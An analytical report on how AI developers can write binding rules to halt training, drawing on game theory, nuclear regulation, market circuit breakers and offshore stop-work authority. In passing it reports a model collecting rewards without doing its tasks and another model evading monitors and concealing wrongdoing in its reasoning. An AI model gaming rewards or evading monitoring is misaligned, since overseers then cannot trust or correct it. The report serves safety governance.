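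These numbers are less certain than they look. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had been only four months behind the best closed models since January. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and US models at as little as 3 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*, though they expect it to grow in 2027. The lag is hard to measure partly because capability rises in jumps with each release. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a trailing developer's model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier model from the leader, so the estimated lag depends on whether one compares it with the leader's model that scored just above it or just below it.

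Published estimates also miss unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Alder knows how good its own unreleased models are but can only guess at Birch's, so it cannot be sure how far ahead it is.

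Most of these figures are also based on past data, so they may well understate how long a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

### What a rival's choice does to the sum

So far, Birch has always kept going. If Birch can halt too, each company's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets this out in a series of payoff tables. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the best people at every kind of mental work.) The paper is mainly about states, but its tables apply equally well to two companies. In one version, each side scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

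| Alder | Birch | Alder's payoff | With a penalty of 1.5 on racing | When shared restraint is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Halts | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Halts | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of payoffs, Alder does better by racing whether Birch halts (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Birch can reason the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by halting.

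Racing gains Alder one point whether Birch races or halts, so any penalty above 1, such as 1.5, makes halting the better choice in both cases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a different table, in which mutual racing scores 2, to represent people who think a race is not very dangerous. In that table, a penalty of 1.5 makes halting better only if Birch also halts, and the penalty must exceed 2 to make halting better whatever Birch does.

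The last column shows a game in which each side would stop if it were sure the other would too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum produce this result without a penalty, by changing two payoffs. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, who can steal the leading model or sabotage the project. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation makes AI safer and war less likely. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone.

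If Alder puts the chance that Birch halts at q, halting is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so halting is better once q is above one third. This calculation shouldn't carry much weight, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, not the numbers. But it does show that in a stag hunt Alder may not need to be close to certain that Birch will halt. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder would race even if it were certain of what Birch would do.

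Which game the companies are in depends largely on how dangerous they think a race is and how much they think the winner gets. Evidence can change these beliefs, but Alder and Birch may well interpret the same evidence differently.

### A model of corner-cutting

The payoff tables allow only two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who choose how careful to be. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

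Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. A large μ means skill counts for more than corner-cutting.

Take the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

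s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. More rivals and more enmity both make every team less careful.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
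| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners on safety to stay in front. Where everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety rises in proportion to Δ, its lead over the second team, and equals Δ/e until it reaches complete safety.

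There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Extra rivals can also reduce the danger when skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own skill. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

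Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, companies choose when to release an AI system that gets better and safer with time, and whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market. They would all rather wait, but each can gain by releasing just before a rival, so they release too early. Additional competitors make this worse. Qi also finds that voluntary promises to wait can hold if rivals can observe them and detect a breach.

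The two models' conclusions about openness are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong and his co-authors consider knowledge of how capable a rival is, while Qi considers knowledge of whether a rival has kept its word. Alder and Birch would probably do best to let each other confirm that training has stopped without revealing how good their AI models are. That may be difficult, since an inspector who checks whether training has stopped will often learn something about the models' capabilities.

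Neither model includes a halt as such, and both assume that companies calculate correctly. The condition for keeping a halt also assumes that Alder does the calculation and acts on the result.

### An experiment with a race

People may not weigh the risk that carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on an online game in which pairs of people played competing companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a large prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything they had earned. That risk grew with the share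 of rounds they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338. They had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent (a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations). A separate test of risk appetite also did not predict how people played. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

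Among the simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, the rational choice is to start Safe and then copy the other player at 90 percent, but to start Unsafe at 60 percent. The players behaved much the same in both groups, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter a developer by making p or H a bit larger.

The other player's last move did seem to matter, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the statistical model planned beforehand, the same effect was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

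The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were no more careful when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their figures show associations, not causes. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a decision at Alder would put strangers at risk.

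The experiment gives modest support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, and less to the idea that companies turn reckless when they fall behind. The result is also a reason to leave a margin when setting F, since the people who decide in June may give more weight to what Birch is doing than to the odds.

### Whether halting alone is pointless

Many people at frontier developers believe that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. Axios reported that the employees who called in July for tools to pace AI blamed "intense competitive pressure". After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going (quoted in Qi). Dario Amodei made the same point about countries in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, calling the claim that China would jump ahead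 if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

A rival that carries on raises G, because Alder loses ground each week that it pauses. It also lowers p, because Alder prevents less harm by stopping if Birch is about to build the same dangerous model.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that pausing is irrational however dangerous AI may be. It assumes that the first developer to pass some threshold wins permanently, and that nobody can rule out a rival getting there in secret. The worst outcome of pausing is then permanent subordination, while the worst outcome of cheating is a limited punishment, so anyone who wants to minimise their greatest possible regret will cheat. A commenter replied that the winner might lose control of the AI it builds, in which case there would be no prize to cheat for. The essayist accepted that this makes the prize uncertain but thought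 it did not solve the problem of secret cheating.

The commenter's reply seems stronger. The essay's argument works only if the list of worst outcomes leaves out a disaster caused by the cheat's own model, and that disaster is the reason for pausing. The essay is also about a worldwide pause on the way to superintelligence, and much less is at stake in a three-month halt to repair one model.

One better reply for a company in Alder's position is that a leader can give up lead time, as Alder would for a three-month repair. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

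It is hard to decide how much of a lead to give up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, but said that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to want as large a lead as possible, and a leader that thinks this way will never feel able to stop. Alder could avoid this by stating in January how many months of its lead it would give up, before it has a failed model and a nervous board.

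A halt also warns others of danger, as Williams and Freund argued when Anthropic dropped its pledge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that restraint makes rivals less likely to race, because a country or company that races convinces others that they must race too. They decline to say whether anyone should hold back against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. These effects are plausible but hard to rely on. Birch might conclude that Alder has run into ordinary technical trouble and is calling it caution, especially if Alder keeps the test results secret.

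One reply is that a follower may slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that America's leading developers have about 16 times as much computing power as China's. That should put them 13 months ahead, but the institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had valued computing power more highly, estimating that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years.

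If this is right, a follower slows somewhat once it catches up with what the leader has released. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers' computing power or methods would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. If they merely held back finished models for six months, the true gap might not shrink, because Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy.

A halt by the leader may slow its rivals less than their copying suggests. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, and that Chinese developers are also making real innovations. As American companies get better at preventing copying, their rivals will depend on them less, so a halt will slow those rivals less. Anthropic reports that its new defences have cut the data that copiers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. A halt in training also takes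 time to slow rivals, since the leader may still have finished models waiting for release.

If Birch could move only half as fast without Alder to follow, it would need six months to close a three-month gap, and a three-month halt would use up only half of Alder's lead. But the estimates concern Chinese companies with a sixteenth of the computing power, and Birch may have as many chips and good researchers as Alder. Without evidence to the contrary, Alder should assume in January that Birch will keep going at full speed.

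## Writing the trigger, the scope and the way out

Alder announced in January that it would stop training its next model if the model failed a safety test. This wording leaves Alder room to reinterpret its promise, a problem Schelling warned about. Alder could run the test late, or restart training after a week because its own managers were satisfied, and nobody could show that it had broken its word. Even a large penalty would do little if Alder could avoid it this easily.

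Anyone writing a halt rule has to answer at least seven questions. The clauses in the right-hand column are invented, and their numbers are only examples.

| Question | What Alder announced | A tighter clause |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt? | A failed safety test | A failed test, or no completed test by a fixed date |
| What must stop? | Training of the next model | All training above a stated amount of computing power, and any use of the failed model in research |
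| What may continue? | Nothing stated | Sales of existing models, and repair and safety work on the failed model in isolation |
| How fast? | Nothing stated | Within 24 hours of the result |
| Who settles doubt? | Alder's managers, by default | A named outside assessor, with training off until the assessor decides |
| What lifts the halt? | Nothing stated | A pass on the same test and on a second one that Alder did not design |
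| Who can change the rule? | Alder's managers, at any time | The board, for training runs that begin at least six months later |

Lawmakers have mostly left the same gaps. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained when operation could resume. The nuclear industry answered nearly all of these questions decades ago.

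### Limits and clocks at nuclear plants

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires every licence to run an American power reactor to include operating limits. Some of these limits are set closer to the point of disaster than others.

- A *safety limit* protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, find the cause and report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator may not restart until the NRC agrees.
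- Automatic protective devices have settings that fall short of the safety limit, so that the machinery corrects the fault before the reactor reaches it.
- A *limiting condition for operation* is the least working equipment with which a plant may run. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications already permit.

A nuclear plant that falls below a limiting condition usually faces a deadline. The NRC has explained that safety systems have backups so that no single failure disables them, and that a plant that has lost a backup is still protected but has no margin left. The operator therefore gets a fixed time to repair it. One plant's specifications, in the NRC's files, also set a deadline for situations that no other clause covers. The plant must reach hot shutdown within eight hours and cold shutdown within the next 30, unless the operator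 corrects the fault first.

Alder could borrow this fairly directly. If one of two monitors on a training run failed, its engineers might have 48 hours to restore it before the run had to stop. OpenAI's rule from August sets a similar deadline, though for single jobs: staff have 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false. Once somebody gives the order to stop a research job, OpenAI's "Control Room" system cuts off further output from its models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report in the Chinese technology press.

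Shutting down a reactor can be risky. The NRC's *Issue 59* compared shutting down with continuing to run when some of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown was already weak. Shutting down can interrupt the reactor's water supply, which is the event the weakened equipment is meant to handle. A training run is easier to stop safely, because engineers can save a copy of the model and resume from it later. But a halt that also stopped the people studying the fault would delay the repair, so the rule should name the work that may continue. When OpenAI moved its paused research to more secure systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

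### How Davis-Besse put off its shutdown

A time limit is useful only if someone triggers it. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why not. FirstEnergy, which operated one of these plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant closed for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

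Davis-Besse's technical specifications allowed no leak through this part of the reactor, and a confirmed leak would have required a shutdown within hours. But nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the plant down to look. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* that the decision is easy when a component covered by the specifications has clearly broken, because the time limit is already written down. At Davis-Besse, a leak was strongly suspected but not confirmed, so the decision went to negotiation.

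NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December. FirstEnergy objected, and the two sides settled on 16 February, roughly halfway between the dates each had wanted, with extra precautions until then. In March, during repairs, workers found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized cavity through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water. The plant did not restart until March 2004.

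The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the standard was reasonable assurance of safety. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

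The shutdown at Davis-Besse slipped by six weeks because the trigger depended on an inspection that the operator could postpone, even though the plant had a strict rule, an outside regulator with legal power, and no rival three months behind. An AI developer controls when it tests, how hard it tries to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and who sees the results, which is why one clause treats a missing test as a failed one. Without that clause, Alder could most easily avoid a halt in June by delaying its test until August.

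### A fixed rule or a judgement

Alder could write down in January the score at which it will stop work in June, or it could promise to look at all the evidence and decide then. Outsiders can see a breach more easily if the score is fixed. Deciding in June lets Alder consider things that nobody foresaw, but the people making the decision will be under heavy pressure to continue.

Anthropic began with fairly fixed triggers and later made them less so. In October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a fixed safety margin and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Its reasons were sensible. Tests written in advance may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and the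 best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Even a threshold defined in words has proved hard to keep fixed. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic counted a model as crossing its threshold for automated research if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which AI tools were speeding research up dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic may well be right to exclude them, since it wants to catch a runaway acceleration, but it made the change while its own models were approaching the threshold.

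Alder can specify who has to prove what, even if it can't specify the test. Its rule can let training continue until somebody shows that the model is dangerous, or stop training until somebody shows that the model is safe enough. Under the second kind of rule, doubt leads to a halt. Anthropic's doubts about its research threshold in February did not lead to a halt, but OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August led it to pause some work, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

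OpenAI has since gone further in this direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to release. If reviewers take the task seriously, this is stronger than a promise to stop on bad news, because development no longer continues by default when there is delay or confusion. But OpenAI's own staff write the documents and, for the most part, accept them.

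### When most alarms are false

A rule that stops work whenever there is doubt will often stop work on safe models. Suppose 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and Alder's test catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 19 of them along with 49 of the 980 safe ones. Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or about 28 percent, are correct.

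The test is good by most standards, but dangerous models are so rare that many of its alarms will be false. Alder's board will notice only that the company keeps stopping for no apparent reason while Birch gains on it. There is more than a one in three chance that the first three alarms will all be false, and by then somebody will probably have proposed dropping the rule.

A developer that abandons its test because of early false alarms may do so just as the alarms become more reliable. As models become more capable, the share that are dangerous should rise. If it reaches 20 percent, the same test produces 190 real alarms and 40 false ones per 1,000 models, so about 83 percent of alarms are real.

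A second test removes most false alarms if it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. About 18 of the 19 dangerous models will fail again, but only two or three of the 49 safe ones will, so roughly 88 percent of double failures are real. The drawback is that Alder misses about two dangerous models in 20 instead of one. The second test also adds much less if both tests have the same blind spot, for instance because the model can detect that it is being tested.

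The second test also allows a short first halt. Suppose a full halt lasts 13 weeks and the second test takes two. If Alder stopped for 13 weeks after every one of the 68 alarms, it would lose 884 weeks of training. If it instead stops for two weeks while the second test runs, and completes the 13 only if the model fails again, the total falls to about 362 weeks. Developers have also shown they can tolerate a halt of about two weeks. The second test may still be unfinished when the two weeks end, so the rule should keep training off until there is a result.

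### Automatic halts on the stock market

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically, and their first halts are short. On American exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply late in the afternoon. The exchanges introduced the first version of these *circuit breakers* after the crash of October 1987.

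The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time, and the fall never reached 13 percent, though the index closed down 12 percent on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended trading for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

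The two systems differed in the gap between their limits. When American trading resumes after a 7 percent fall, prices can still drop some way before the next halt. In China the gap was only two percentage points, so once trading resumed, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so immediately, and the rush to sell brought on the closure. Economists call this a magnet effect. Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical paper in 1994 that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which can make the halt more likely. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied individual shares on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far a price could move in a day. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. The magnet effect is therefore plausible and has some support, but it does not appear everywhere.

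AI developers might behave in a similar way. If Alder knows that a certain level of capability will trigger a halt, it has reason to do as much as possible first, for example by starting its largest run early or using its current model for research while it still can. If Alder and Birch have both agreed to stop at the same level, each will want to be in the best position when the halt begins. No published evidence shows developers doing this, and markets differ in an important way because selling itself pushes the price towards the limit. A developer can also stay just below the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones or making little effort to get a high score. Earlier and milder limits should reduce both problems. A first threshold that requires only closer monitoring gives Alder little reason to rush, and makes a model just under the second threshold easier to notice.

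### What the developers' rules require

Few published rules come close to answering the seven questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored 12 companies on their halt policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50 percent, and the other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25 percent or less. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on stating their danger thresholds as numbers, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

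| Developer | What it wrote about stopping | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | "Halt further development" at the Critical level | Applies until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Its response may include putting development or release on hold | No duty to do so |
| Meta (2025) | Stop development if safeguards cannot reduce the risk | Only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
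| xAI (2025) | May temporarily shut the system down | Only if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Only if it has a clear lead, or if its close rivals can make the same argument |

Several of these rules weaken when a rival moves first. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's condition has much the same effect with less notice, because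 once a rival's model can help with an attack, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it. The duty to stop may then disappear without any change to the wording of Meta's policy.

Anthropic's wording is the newest and has changed the most since the scoring, because in February the company withdrew its general pledge to pause. The remaining commitment applies to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it does at least as well.

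Under this wording, Alder would probably not have to stop in June. Birch is three months behind, so Alder could not rule out a rival soon having a similar model. Alder also lacks strong evidence that Birch is careful. The clauses cover a leader who is far ahead and a leader among responsible rivals. They don't cover a close race against a careless rival, where a halt is hardest to keep. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which is a statement of intent. Williams and Freund worried in the spring that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

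### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI appears to be the only one of the five to have reached a level at which its published rule called for a halt. Its August halt on Astra covered only the work that did not yet meet the stricter security controls, and OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. Customers could use Astra from 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first announced that the model might be at that level.

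Whether OpenAI's actions in August followed its rule depends on which part of the rule one reads. The table of thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a halt until the company has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A company can specify safeguards in an afternoon, so the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI's actions better fit the framework's general requirement of adequate safeguards during development, and the company seems to have done more than the weaker wording demanded. But Alder should not write a rule with two such different readings, because in June its managers would choose the easier one.

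The release also shows the effect of leaving the exit to judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists real improvements, including much better resistance to misuse and fewer breaches of security restrictions in tests. It also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed these findings and released the model, which is defensible because almost all the evasion occurred when testers asked for it. Astra would have failed a rule that required monitoring to work at least as well as it did on the previous model.

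By then OpenAI was already replacing the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework now that its models were reaching the thresholds in it. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits under which developers would show that their safeguards are good enough before building anything more powerful. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity threshold would be much harder to dispute than "meaningful" risk, and developers can measure perplexity early in training. But it measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. OpenAI also wants the limits to move as safeguards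 improve.

Developers need some freedom to change their rules, since a rule written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026. The question is who may change them and when. A nuclear operator cannot loosen its technical specifications on its own, because they are part of its licence and the NRC has to approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice. It has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

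Until a regulator holds that power, Alder could adopt the delay on rule changes that Kydland and Prescott recommended. A looser rule would apply only to training runs that began at least six months after its publication, while a stricter rule could apply at once. Alder could then correct a bad test for later models, but the model that had just failed would still be bound by the old one. This delay would be a nuisance when the test was plainly broken, so Alder would need the outside assessor, who could set aside a faulty result without changing the rule.

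## Letting staff stop the work: lessons from hazardous industries

Alder's rule covers a model that fails its test in June, but doesn't help an engineer who notices in April, halfway through a training run, that the model has started to behave strangely. Anthropic's staff were in roughly this position in February, when they saw Mythos Preview collecting rewards without doing its tasks. In such situations, oil companies, builders and carmakers often let any worker stop the job. Under *stop-work authority*, a worker who thinks a task is dangerous may halt it without asking permission, the employer may not punish them for it, and work resumes only after somebody has reviewed the danger.

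### The American offshore rule

The United States has required stop-work authority on offshore oil and gas facilities since 2013. The rule, which is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, works like this:

1. A worker sees an "imminent risk or danger", meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.
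2. The worker stops the job or refuses the task. Everyone on the facility has both the authority and the responsibility to do this, without fear of reprisal.
3. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in a safe and orderly way.
4. Work resumes when one named individual decides that the danger has passed or never existed. Somebody must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

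The individual in the last step holds *ultimate work authority*. Everyone on board must always know who this is, including when the role passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, whether attached or close by, one person must hold this authority over all of them. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective. Companies must also teach the stop-work procedure to new arrivals and review it at every safety meeting.

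Anyone can stop the work, but only one person can restart it. This makes sense when a mistaken stop wastes a few hours and a mistaken restart could kill people. The weak point is that the company chooses who decides on the restart. That person need not consult the worker who called the stop, and can write up the reasons afterwards.

Sweden gives a stronger power to a smaller group, the safety representatives chosen by staff. They can suspend work that puts employees' lives or health in immediate and serious danger. The representative informs the employer, aloud or in writing, and records the reasons, as the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains. The suspension stands until the authority rules on it, so management can't order everyone back to work in the meantime.

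### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and exploded. The night shift had switched the pump on without knowing that the day shift had taken a safety valve off it for maintenance. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

Piper Alpha shared an oil pipeline to the shore with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Both kept producing after they learned of the fire, which kept the shared line under pressure, so oil could flow back through Piper's broken pipes and feed the flames. Stopping sooner might not have saved the platform, because separate high-pressure gas pipelines also burst in the heat.

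Each platform had a manager who could shut it down. Cullen concluded that the managers of Claymore and Tartan should have stopped oil production earlier, and that they were ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs. Claymore's manager was reluctant to take the responsibility and spent time consulting the company's office in Aberdeen. Cullen criticized the two managers mainly over authority and preparation, though later accounts often blame the expense of a shutdown, since restarting could take days. He also found that senior managers at Occidental, which ran Piper and Claymore, had been too easily satisfied that the permit system for maintenance was working. The night shift should have learned about the missing valve through that system.

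Tartan belonged to a different company, Texaco, and nobody was in charge of all three platforms. The American rule about a single authority was written for facilities that are attached or close together. Claymore and Tartan were more than ten miles from Piper, so even that rule might not have covered them.

An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake. If Alder halts a training run because the model is behaving dangerously, copies of the model may still be writing code, running experiments or generating training data elsewhere in the company. A stop should therefore cover every job that uses the model, and one person should have the power to order it.

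### Deepwater Horizon

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop the job. The rig belonged to the drilling company Transocean and was finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. A joint investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator reported in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings had contributed to the blowout.

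The clearest warning came a few hours beforehand, when the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check that the cement at the bottom had sealed it. In a sealed well the pressure would have stayed at zero, but on the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, which showed no pressure, accepted a theory that explained away the first reading, and carried on. They had the authority to stop but didn't use it, because they had convinced themselves that the well was sealed.

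The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The presidential commission on the spill, which also reported in 2011, found that many of the decisions that raised the risk of a blowout had saved the companies time and money, intentionally or not. The joint investigation went further and found that BP's cost-saving and time-saving decisions, made without enough thought for what could go wrong, were among the contributing causes.

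A few weeks before the disaster, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig had both a captain and an installation manager, and the Coast Guard found that this caused confusion about who was in command once the emergency began. The offshore regulator proposed its stop-work rule later in 2011. Crowell & Moring's *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements*, a law firm's summary, lists four additions: a right for all personnel to stop dangerous work, a named person with ultimate authority, a plan for involving employees in the safety programme, and guidelines for reporting unsafe conditions.

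### How people use the right to stop

Workers may have a written right to stop work and still not use it. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that stopping depended on the circumstances as well as the individual's willingness. Workers worried about others' reactions, being disbelieved and losing their jobs. They found a formal policy useful because they could cite it as their reason for stopping. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, has reported similar obstacles, including being new to a crew and hearing that "this is how we've always done it".

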